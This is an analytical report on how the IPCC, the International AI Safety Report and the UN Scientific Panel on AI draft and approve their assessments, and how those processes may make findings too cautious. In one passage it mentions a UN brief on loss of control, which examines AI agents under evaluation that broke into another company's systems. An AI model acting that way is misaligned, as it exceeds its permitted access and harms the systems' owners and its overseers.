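# Sources of Caution in the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI

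## How the three bodies produce a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for governments. Its member governments commission each report, scientists write it, and the governments then approve the summary. Two younger bodies do similar work on artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) is a series that the UK commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. All three assess existing research for policymakers and run no experiments of their own.

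Researchers who study the IPCC have argued that its procedures lead it to understate some risks. Some blame the governments that take part in approval, and others blame the habits of scientists who have to agree on a text. The AI bodies do not require government approval but keep much of the rest of the IPCC's process, so comparing the three bodies offers a rough test of the two explanations.

### What counts as caution

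Caution here means a tendency to understate how large, likely or near a risk or change is, compared with what the evidence supports. It does not mean taking precautions, such as banning a chemical before it is proven harmful. A cautious assessment makes such a ban less likely, because it gives a government less reason to act.

Caution also differs from honest uncertainty. Suppose the research supports a 10 to 40 percent chance that some harm occurs by 2040. Authors who write "10 to 40 percent" are uncertain but not cautious. Those who write only "at least 10 percent" are being cautious, even though their statement is true, as are those who drop the subject because they could not agree on a number.

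The UN Panel's first thematic brief concerns the danger that people lose control of AI systems. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable, which makes its position uncertain but not cautious. The outlook to 2030 in the second AI Safety Report is harder to classify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it plausible that progress slows, continues at recent rates or accelerates dramatically. That statement is honest if the evidence in early 2026 favoured none of these paths, but cautious if the evidence clearly favoured one of the faster ones. Its wording alone cannot settle which.

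The standard for judging a report is the evidence available when it was written. A reasonable forecast may turn out wrong once, but a series of forecasts that all err in the same direction is harder to excuse. The same standard applies to reports that overstate a risk.

### Founders, members and money

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Any country that belongs to the UN or the WMO may join, and the members take all major decisions in plenary sessions, according to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*. The IPCC has 195 member governments. Voluntary contributions, mostly from those governments, go into a trust fund that pays for staff, meetings and travel. The IPCC does not pay its authors. Hicks and Ward give 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the physical-science volume of the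 fifth assessment.

The IPCC has completed six full assessments, the first in 1990 and the sixth in March 2023, as well as special reports on single subjects. The seventh will have three main volumes, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, but governments cannot agree on when to publish them. Some want all three in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress. Others want a slower pace. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four candidate timetables, which put the last volume anywhere between September 2028 and July 2029.

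The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the budget and the timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that delegates met online in December, agreed a budget for 2027 and left the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the IPCC's press release on the outcome "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work continues under very difficult conditions.

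The AI Safety Report has no member states and no standing membership. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to back an international report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to lead it, and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The UK will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find the report a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026.

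Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD as having nominated members. The 29 include China but not the United States.

The UN Panel has a firmer legal footing. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created the Panel and requires it to write one summary report a year, add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, and present every year at the Global Dialogue, a UN meeting on AI governance. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly may reconsider the arrangement during a review in its 82nd session, which falls in 2027.

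The same resolution told the UN to find secretariat staff within existing resources and invited voluntary donations, which must be public. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. That Preliminary Report came out on 1 July 2026, and the thematic brief on loss of control followed on 21 September. The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page links it to the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May.

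### From commission to publication

The table compares the three procedures. The explanations after it trace how each body produced one report: the IPCC's special report on extreme weather and disasters (released in 2011 and 2012), the AI Safety Report of February 2026, and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report.

| Stage | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission and scope | Governments decide to start a report and approve its outline | Bletchley governments gave the mandate; the chair sets the scope | The General Assembly set the mandate and excluded military AI; the Panel picks topics within it |
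| Choice of authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the IPCC's elected scientific officers select | The chair appoints the writers; governments nominate only the advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Evidence | Published research up to a cut-off date, with preference for peer-reviewed work | High-quality sources, including work without peer review | Existing research, including preprints, company reports and news |
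| Drafting | Large author teams write successive drafts over years | Over 30 writers work under the chair, lead writers and chapter leads | The 40 members write, with editing help from UN staff |
| Review | Experts, then experts and governments, then governments on the summary | Subject experts, then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society | The members themselves; wider consultation comes after the first report |
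| Final decision on the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole | The chair; advisers who disagree may add a note | Broad consensus among members; no UN approval |
| Publication | A cycle of several years, plus special reports | Roughly yearly, around the AI summits, with short updates | Yearly, for the Global Dialogue, with thematic briefs between |

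More than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo in March 2009 to advise on whether the IPCC should write about extreme events, and governments made the decision a month later in Antalya (*IPCC Process*). Bengio had more latitude, because the rulebook for the first AI Safety Report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), leaves the scope to the chair. For the second edition, his team narrowed the scope, after consultation, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN Panel would cover such broader concerns. The UN Panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks but excludes the military domain, so the Panel also leaves aside chemical and biological misuse as far as it concerns the military. Readers may take the omission of a risk as reassurance,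 even though the report has not understated it.

Governments nominate IPCC authors, and scientists elected by those governments choose among the nominees. The chair of the AI Safety Report picks its writers and a group of senior advisers, while government nominees only give advice. Governments vote on who writes the UN Panel's reports but not on their content. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied to join the Panel during an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, bars UN employees and requires members to keep disclosing conflicts of interest. Members also promise to take no instructions from any government.

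The three bodies have different rules and practices for evidence. The IPCC has a written procedure for the use of literature and a separate protocol for handling possible errors. Because the field moves quickly, the British rulebook for the AI Safety Report accepts some sources without peer review, as long as they are of high quality. The UN Panel went furthest in using recent sources. Its Preliminary Report cites an Associated Press story about a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, dated 1 June 2026, a month before the report's release. It also cites company documents, including Anthropic's technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Such sources make a report current, but fewer people have checked their claims.

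IPCC authors write first, second and final drafts, with review in between. The second AI Safety Report had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and a larger group of contributors from universities, think tanks and research organisations. The UN Panel had the least time. Its members met online more than 60 times and in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Three United Nations University staff members helped draft and edit the report, answering to the Panel on matters of substance. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office.

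An older text of the IPCC rules, *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, gives experts normally eight weeks, and at least six, to comment before governments join the review. Review editors then check that authors have dealt with the comments. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), they also make sure that genuine controversies appear in the text. For the AI Safety Report, outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 industry reviewers, so companies that make the systems could comment on the assessment of their risks. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. The UN Panel describes its Preliminary Report as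 a foundation for consultation with outside experts, so the wider scrutiny comes after first publication.

The three bodies differ most in how they make the final decision on the text. IPCC delegates, with the authors in the room, must agree on each sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. According to an IPCC (2018) fact sheet, governments accept the underlying chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through them line by line. After acceptance, authors may make only minor edits and changes needed to make the chapters consistent with the summary, so an edit that delegates win in the summary can also change the chapters.

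The rules for the first AI Safety Report required the chair to seek consensus among the advisers and then decide. Advisers who still disagreed had the right to a dissent note in a footnote or an appendix. For the second edition, the writing team jointly has "full discretion" over the content, while the chair keeps ultimate responsibility. The UN Panel claims a "broad consensus" among its 40 members and does not expect any of them to endorse every point. The UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings.

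IPCC delegates approved the summary on extreme events in November 2011, some 32 months after the Oslo meeting, and the full report followed in March 2012. The AI Safety Report took about a year, from the start of planning in February 2025 to February 2026. The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July. Its September brief, an advance unedited version about an incident from that summer, came out faster still. Speed should reduce understatement caused by old data, but it also leaves less time to catch mistakes of overstatement or understatement.

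### One chair, two AI bodies

The two AI bodies share people, so they are not independent tests of a new design. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the second AI Safety Report. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, supplied part of that report's secretariat, and says that several members of its community contributed to the UN report.

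The evidence overlaps too. The Preliminary Report cites the 2026 AI Safety Report on the continuing progress of AI capabilities and on the "evidence dilemma", the idea that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than one body's opinion, but much weaker than agreement between two independent bodies.

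Bengio helps lead both AI reports, so where they differ in how firmly they state the same risk, his own views are a weaker explanation, and rules, membership or date are better ones. This only partly controls for his views, because his power differs between the two bodies. The AI Safety Report's original rules gave the chair the final say on wording. The UN Panel's members elected Bengio and Ressa to facilitate a group of 40, from fields as varied as machine learning, children's rights and philosophy.

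### Six pressures toward caution

At each stage someone gains a chance to weaken a finding. Six pressures matter most.

1. Government approval: where every delegation must accept a sentence, one that dislikes it can hold out until the authors soften it.
2. Other government influence: governments that nominate experts, write the mandate or pay the bills can keep a subject or a blunt author out before drafting starts.
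3. Agreement among authors: a group that wants a common text tends to settle on the claim that its most doubtful member can accept.
4. Evidence rules and deadlines: a preference for peer-reviewed work, or an evidence cut-off (the date after which authors consider no new research), shuts out the latest results, which in a fast-moving field may be the most worrying ones.
5. Wording of uncertainty: calibrated language, meaning fixed terms such as the IPCC's "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent, can make a grave but less probable outcome sound remote, or push authors to leave it out.
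6. Outside review: authors who expect critics to punish an exaggeration more harshly than an understatement will trim their claims in advance.

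## Government approval of the text

Both AI bodies dropped government approval, the first of the six pressures. Whether that makes their reports less cautious depends on how government delegates change an IPCC summary. The usual view is that they weaken it. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *IPCC & IPBES* (2026), a review of global environmental assessments concluded that line-by-line approval often yields lowest-common-denominator texts that sound cautious and play down urgency. Comparisons of drafts with approved summaries show more mixed effects.

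### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC (2013) procedures define adoption as a level of endorsement between line-by-line approval of the summary and acceptance of the chapters as a whole. Delegates adopt a text by endorsing it section by section. They do this for the longer part of a Synthesis Report (the volume that draws together the others in an assessment) and for the overview chapters of the IPCC's guides to counting emissions. The cover of an accepted volume must carry a notice that the working group, the IPCC division responsible for it, accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

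Government delegates scrutinize the summary, the shortest text, most closely. A finding they strike from it normally stays in the chapters, where fewer officials will see it.

For a Synthesis Report, delegates first provisionally approve a summary of five to ten pages, then go through the longer report about a page at a time. Where the two differ, the authors revise the longer report to match the summary. Because every government may attend a working group's session, the IPCC's full membership may later note substantial disagreements but may not change the summary approved at that session.

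### How a session works

Government objections can change a summary before the approval session begins. Governments send written comments on a draft, and about fifty authors revise it with the scientists who co-chair the working group and their staff. They drop some of the statements that drew hostile comments and decide to defend others. In 2022, the working group on cutting emissions replaced a figure that rated the feasibility of various options with text before the session. *Inside the IPCC*, an ethnography of the sixth assessment, reports that the group did this because the literature was new to the IPCC, governments had attacked the figure in their comments, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about it. The figure stayed in the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not go through line by line.

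Authors sometimes respond to the same warnings by strengthening their case. In 2013 the physical-science group wanted to include the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide humanity can emit before warming passes a given level. The authors had learned from comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they made sure each sentence in their chapter had backing, as Lahn's *Changing climate change* (2020) recounts. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil still opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Governments approved the reference, but only after every other part of the summary.

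A session normally lasts a week. Staff project the summary on a screen and highlight each sentence in yellow while delegates discuss it, green once they approve it, or purple if they put it off. Any delegation may object that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced or too close to telling governments what to do, and the authors then explain it or offer new wording on the spot. When nobody else asks for the floor, the chair brings down the gavel to mark the sentence as approved.

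De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* uses sessions observed between 2014 and 2022 to describe what happens when an objection persists. If only a few delegations are unhappy, they huddle with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting that can run for days. Two government delegates lead it, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and both must stay neutral. The group brings any wording it agrees on back to the full session. If the group cannot agree, the rules allow the summary to record the disagreement, for example in a footnote. But delegates dislike seeing their country named there and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree to delete the disputed sentence.

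Authors have power in these exchanges. Delegates may not bring in material that the chapters do not assess, and participants often say that the authors "hold the pen". De Pryck notes that accepting a change without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

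Short of resigning, authors can do little more than refuse unsupported claims, and they cannot force governments to accept supported ones. Slides by Skea (2025), the IPCC's chair, quote the rule that participants must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. A sentence therefore needs the assent of the authors and of practically every delegation that cares about it, and when one of them holds out, the sentence is likely to be weakened or dropped. This process protects a summary well against exaggeration but does little to prevent understatement. Authors may also be less firm in refusing claims than this suggests. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias such reports.

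Delegations that can outlast the others also have an advantage. Only about forty governments take an active part, and each may speak as often as it wants. The 2022 session on cutting emissions ended more than 40 hours late, and the 2023 session on the Synthesis Report ended 49 hours late, after many delegates from developing countries had left. One lead author told the ethnographers that "at 4 am you just say yes". Another said that some governments had held everything up because they knew that desperate participants would give them what they wanted.

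### What changes between the draft and the approved text

Delegates may delete, soften, lengthen or clarify a finding. Deleting or softening a finding, or adding qualifications to it, can make a summary too cautious. Clarifying it or lengthening it in other ways does not.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) provides the fullest measurement of how government approval changes the text. It compares the drafts that governments received with the approved versions for the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. The number of figures rose in four and fell in two.

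For one of the eight, the 2014 summary on climate impacts, the researchers catalogued all 886 changes and assigned each up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Authors made 598 of the changes before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during it. The earlier changes were mostly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation, while those made during the session leaned more toward policy relevance and additional examples. Adjusting how heavily a statement was qualified, the purpose closest to softening, made up about 5 percent of all purposes assigned and 6 percent of those assigned to changes made in the session.

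That seems a good result for government approval, but it has limits. A count gives a minor wording fix the same weight as a badly weakened headline statement. Changes of emphasis or balance, which accounted for another 17 percent of purposes in the session, may also soften a finding. Mach and a co-author, Christopher Field, were also insiders. Both had edited that volume, and Field had co-chaired the working group.

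The growth in length is also hard to interpret. In 2022 delegates settled disputes over the emissions summary largely by adding text and footnotes, which made the summary a third longer, and one author complained that governments "got us to add so many qualifiers". But in 2013 the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275 and still kept a finding that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed.

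Deletions are rarer than additions and easier to see. Mach and colleagues divided the words removed from each summary by the words added. The ratio was 0.17 or lower for six of the eight summaries, 0.33 for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts. Other accounts describe the approval sessions for those last two summaries as unusually tense. The tension may have caused the deletions, or authors may have rewritten the drafts so heavily that delegates could not keep up, which made the sessions tense.

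Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions, while they were preparing for what became the Paris Agreement. The approved summary lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Grouping countries this way implies which of them should do more, and several governments did not want that in a text others could quote in the negotiations. The summary's section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

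Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter behind that section, wrote to the working group's co-chairs on 17 April. He published the letter in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins 2014). In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments had found the deleted text inconsistent with their positions in the climate negotiations but had not questioned its validity. Stavins argued that the IPCC should not put country representatives in the "fundamentally untenable position" of reviewing text on international cooperation for unanimous approval, and he doubted that such a process could produce a sound and complete text. The three co-chairs replied on 28 April in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) and called his questions "relevant and important".

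Stavins was defending his own text, but the word counts support his account of how much was deleted. The deleted material covered who emits and how well treaties work, not how severe climate change will be, so the deletions are a kind of censorship but not clear cases of caution. A deletion from the 2014 Synthesis Report comes closer. Delegates dropped a 156-word box on findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the goal of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate. Earlier that year, delegates had approved a box on the same subject in the summary on impacts, and it came out a third longer. Mach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the sessions ran and how the scientists chairing them managed them.

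Country categories caused another dispute in 2022, over a figure in the emissions summary that showed investment needs by region and type of economy. The United States rejected the division into developed and developing countries. China vetoed a version without it, and the co-chair removed the figure, saying the group was losing it "potentially because of four words". The figure stayed in the Technical Summary and later appeared in the longer part of the Synthesis Report. The United States accepted it there but recorded its objection to the categories in the minutes.

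The best-documented case of softening comes from the 2022 session on impacts. The draft described the risks of overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C for some decades and then falls back. The Chinese delegation objected that there was too little data to assess the impacts of overshoot, and wanted several mentions of 1.5°C removed. A contact group met over four days without reaching agreement, and by the end China was the only country still objecting. The compromise added a sentence that model-based assessments of overshoot are limited and a footnote acknowledging limited evidence. It also turned a plain reference to 1.5°C into an example ("e.g., above 1.5°C"). The section's headline kept its high-confidence statement that overshoot would bring additional severe risks for many human and natural systems. If the evidence on overshoot really was thin, the added caveats were accurate rather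 than cautious.

The definition of caution more exactly fits the testimony of another author, who said governments had pressed the authors to moderate some conclusions that this author thought had enough evidence, and "maybe I gave in too much". EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers had succeeded in weakening the message of the 2023 Synthesis Report. It relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet with access to the session.

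A single sentence can give a misleading impression of a summary as a whole. De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, used ethnographic methods to study how delegates and authors agreed on the summary of the 2014 Synthesis Report. De Pryck found that they accepted the whole document as a set of compromises from different stages, rather than agreeing on each statement. Authors and governments each wanted their perspectives somewhere in the text. A weak sentence in one paragraph may therefore have been accepted in exchange for a strong one in another. Because of the same trading, readers can quote the summary in support of both urgent action and continued fossil fuel extraction.

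### The case for approval

Defenders of government approval see it as a benefit rather than a concession by science to politics. Christopher Field called it "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, because scientists get to test their explanations on the people who will use them, and governments get to sharpen messages they need. De Pryck likewise judges that most comments in approval sessions make the summary clearer, and that some provide a "reality check" on abstract statements.

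Approval also gives a say to governments that had little influence earlier. Authors from rich countries shape the chapters more than authors from poor ones, and one author told the ethnographers that this is why developing countries play a bigger role at the end. Objections that look like obstruction may be attempts to correct an unbalanced draft.

The main argument for government approval, however, is that it commits governments to the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the fourth assessment and so had "full ownership of its contents". A government that has agreed to every sentence can hardly dispute the science later in the climate negotiations. Campaigners also rely on this approval when they cite the summaries as evidence in climate cases. A slightly milder text approved by 195 governments may therefore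 have more influence than a sharper one they can ignore.

It is uncertain how much approving a report commits governments to its findings. After the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Even if delegates are committed to the findings, legislators may not be. British parliamentarians underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. This is weak evidence against approval, since parliamentarians do not attend the approval sessions and might know even less without them. Few governments now openly question the basic science, and approval is probably part of the reason.

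### Two AI reports without a vote

Neither AI body has a government approval session. Government nominees send written comments on drafts of the AI Safety Report, which resembles the stage at which authors made two thirds of the changes to the IPCC's 2014 impacts summary. But nobody at either AI body can block a sentence until the authors agree to change it.

The interim AI Safety Report of May 2024 carried a short dissent from the Irish representative, who found its general tone "excessively negative". *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) reports that the British rules gave the chair full editorial control, so the objection became a note and the text did not change. At the IPCC, a delegation with the same view could have contested each sentence it found too negative. If the Irish representative was right, the chair's control protected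 an overstatement that an approval session might have caught.

Because governments do not approve the text of the AI reports, they are less committed to the findings. A government that nominated an adviser to the AI Safety Report can ignore its findings without contradicting anything it agreed to. Governments will hear the UN Panel's report every year at the Global Dialogue, but their 2025 consensus was on setting up the Panel, not on its findings. They also miss the week of argument in which IPCC delegates learn the reasons for particular word choices, which some defenders of the approval process value as much as the approved text. These drawbacks probably matter less today than they would at the IPCC, because AI has no treaty like the climate convention under which governments would have to rely on the findings.

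### Proposals to give governments a vote

Two groups of researchers thought this drawback too serious and designed ways for governments to decide on the text. Pouget and colleagues published their proposal in August 2024, after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They recommended two reports. The UN would produce one through a process like the IPCC's, which would closely involve member states, take several years per cycle and cover a broad range of subjects, including benefits. Independent scientists outside the UN would write the other, a yearly assessment limited to the risks of advanced AI.

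They split the work because they thought no single process could be both fast and politically binding. Involving policymakers in drafting builds acceptance, but it slows the work and can dilute the findings, especially where evidence is uncertain, as it is for the likelihood of future scenarios and for much of what matters about AI. They also conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, given how politicised it had become.

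Governments took only half of this advice. The independent yearly report continues, but the UN chose a panel of individual experts, close to the design that Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They feared that a scientist-led process under the UN would weaken the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that member states can give. The Panel chose loss of control, one of the gravest risks, as its first special subject, and its brief on it counts against the fear of weakened content, but the concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss.

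In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a faster approval process in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then review it. The experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority voted to change it, though any council member could add a footnote of dissent. If the council could not reach consensus on the report, a two-thirds majority could approve it.

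On a council of 40, two thirds means 27 votes. A state that wanted a softer sentence would need 26 allies, whereas at the IPCC a single persistent delegation can be enough. The default matters as much as the threshold, because under this proposal a disputed sentence would stay as the experts wrote it, while at the IPCC it tends to be shortened or cut when delegates cannot agree. Footnotes would also show readers who objected. IPCC delegates dread such footnotes as a sign of failed consensus, but delegates might mind them less in a body that expected them.

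The proposal is weaker than the IPCC's procedure in that twenty-seven states could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections. Fourteen states voting together could also block the whole report, which would give them leverage over passages they could not amend on their own. Morse and colleagues deliberately accepted some political influence because they expected states to publicise and use a report they had approved. They rejected the IPCC's consensus rule mainly because it is slow, and a panel that reports every year cannot spend long on a disputed line.

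Neither design is in force. Governments will have their next formal opportunity to ask for a vote when the General Assembly reviews the Panel in its 82nd session.

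## Appointments, mandates and money

Governments that cannot vote on a text can still decide who writes it, what it may cover, who pays for it and whether the body that produces it continues. Any of these decisions could soften a report without edits to its text. For example, authors who need a grant renewed might avoid offending the donor. But the opportunity to influence a report is not evidence that anyone did, and influence is documented only where public evidence ties a change in membership, scope or findings to a government, company or donor.

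By that standard, governments have clearly shaped the UN Panel's scope and membership rules. There is far less evidence that governments or donors have softened a finding.

### One host for the AI Safety Report

The AI Security Institute, which supplies the AI Safety Report's secretariat, is part of a UK government department. Civil servants therefore help to organise a report that may embarrass companies the UK wants to attract. But the institute's job is to study the risks of advanced AI, and a report that played them down would probably weaken the case for its budget. Any bias from the secretariat therefore seems at least as likely to be towards overstating the risks as towards caution.

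The UK is a temporary host, and any participating country might be the next one, so the writers have a reason to keep them all content. A new host could also change the terms, including the chair's authority over the text.

The Expert Advisory Panel gives governments a more direct channel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists the nominees and gives them two tasks, to advise the chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. About half of the 28 people countries had named by then worked for a ministry or state agency. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and the French one coordinated AI policy in the directorate for enterprises. Other nominees included professors and, from Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony.

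An official who reads a draft knows which sentences will cause trouble for a minister, and someone who must promote the findings at home has a reason to prefer findings that the government can accept. The Irish dissent of 2024 is a public example of a nominee pressing for a milder tone, though it did not change the text. Successful pressure would be harder to trace, because a comment that the writers accept produces no dissent note.

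The second edition, published in February 2026, lists no American nominee, so the United States left at some point after July 2025. The report was published anyway, and the United States lost its chance to comment on it. Leaving is therefore a poor way to soften a text, unless the writers tone down a later edition to win the country back, and there is no evidence that they have.

### How the UN Panel's mandate took shape

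Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, negotiated the UN Panel's mandate for 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he writes that the contentious point was the Panel's independence from governments. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating its experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies, and that UN agencies, which compete for AI mandates and donor money, should give it only administrative and logistical support.

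Oweke was a party to this dispute, but statements from both sides on the day of adoption fit his account. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025) records. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, stressed sovereignty and said they had shown "considerable flexibility".

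Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The second, third and fourth drafts can be compared with the UN General Assembly's final text.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft (24 June 2025) | Fourth draft (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration, alongside other nominations | Same | No mention | Due consideration; no mention of other nominations |
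| Cap on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Conflicts of interest | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure | Same | Same |
| Hearings before the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Same | Same |
| Military AI | No explicit limit on the Panel | Resolution covers only non-military AI | Limit extends to the Panel's activities | Same |
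| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Same | Same |
| Review in the 82nd session | Obligatory | Optional | Same | Same |

None of the four versions lets governments review or approve the Panel's text, so that option was already gone by the second draft. The versions also lack the guidance role that Oweke says the developing countries wanted, and the hearings are the closest thing to it. The nominations clause does follow the split he describes. It disappeared in July and came back in August, which looks like a win for the developing countries, although the drafts do not record who asked for each change.

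The table simplifies two of the changes. The second draft encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The later versions made disclosure compulsory but dropped those words, so what members must disclose is less exactly defined. The Assembly no longer has to review the Panel, but the new wording allows it to decide on the "continuation" of the Panel's terms of reference, which puts the Panel's survival openly in question.

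Governments also lowered the political stakes of the Global Dialogue, which the Panel informs. The third draft provided for a separate resolution on AI governance and the fourth for a negotiated declaration, but the adopted text provides only for consultations on "common understandings". IPCC delegates fight over wording partly because it will come up again in climate negotiations. As long as the Global Dialogue produces nothing comparable, governments have less reason to pressure the Panel.

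Governments gave up another source of control over the new UN Panel, apparently without meaning to. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments writes the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel and adopted a vague resolution instead, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the procedures.

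### Forty names and one vote

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates for the UN Scientific Panel on AI, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* (2026). On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people the Secretary-General recommended, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

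The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* (2026) reports that she also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

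The complaint about transparency is partly justified. A Secretary-General who needs a majority has a reason to leave out candidates whom powerful states would oppose, and outsiders would not see this happen. Nobody has shown that it did, and Bengio's selection suggests that any such exclusion was limited. He is one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI, and the other members elected him co-chair.

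Governments had very little control over individual appointments because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank whom Russia had nominated. It could not vote on him separately, so it abstained, and he joined the Panel. The United States could not block individual members either, and two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, now sit on a body that their government opposes.

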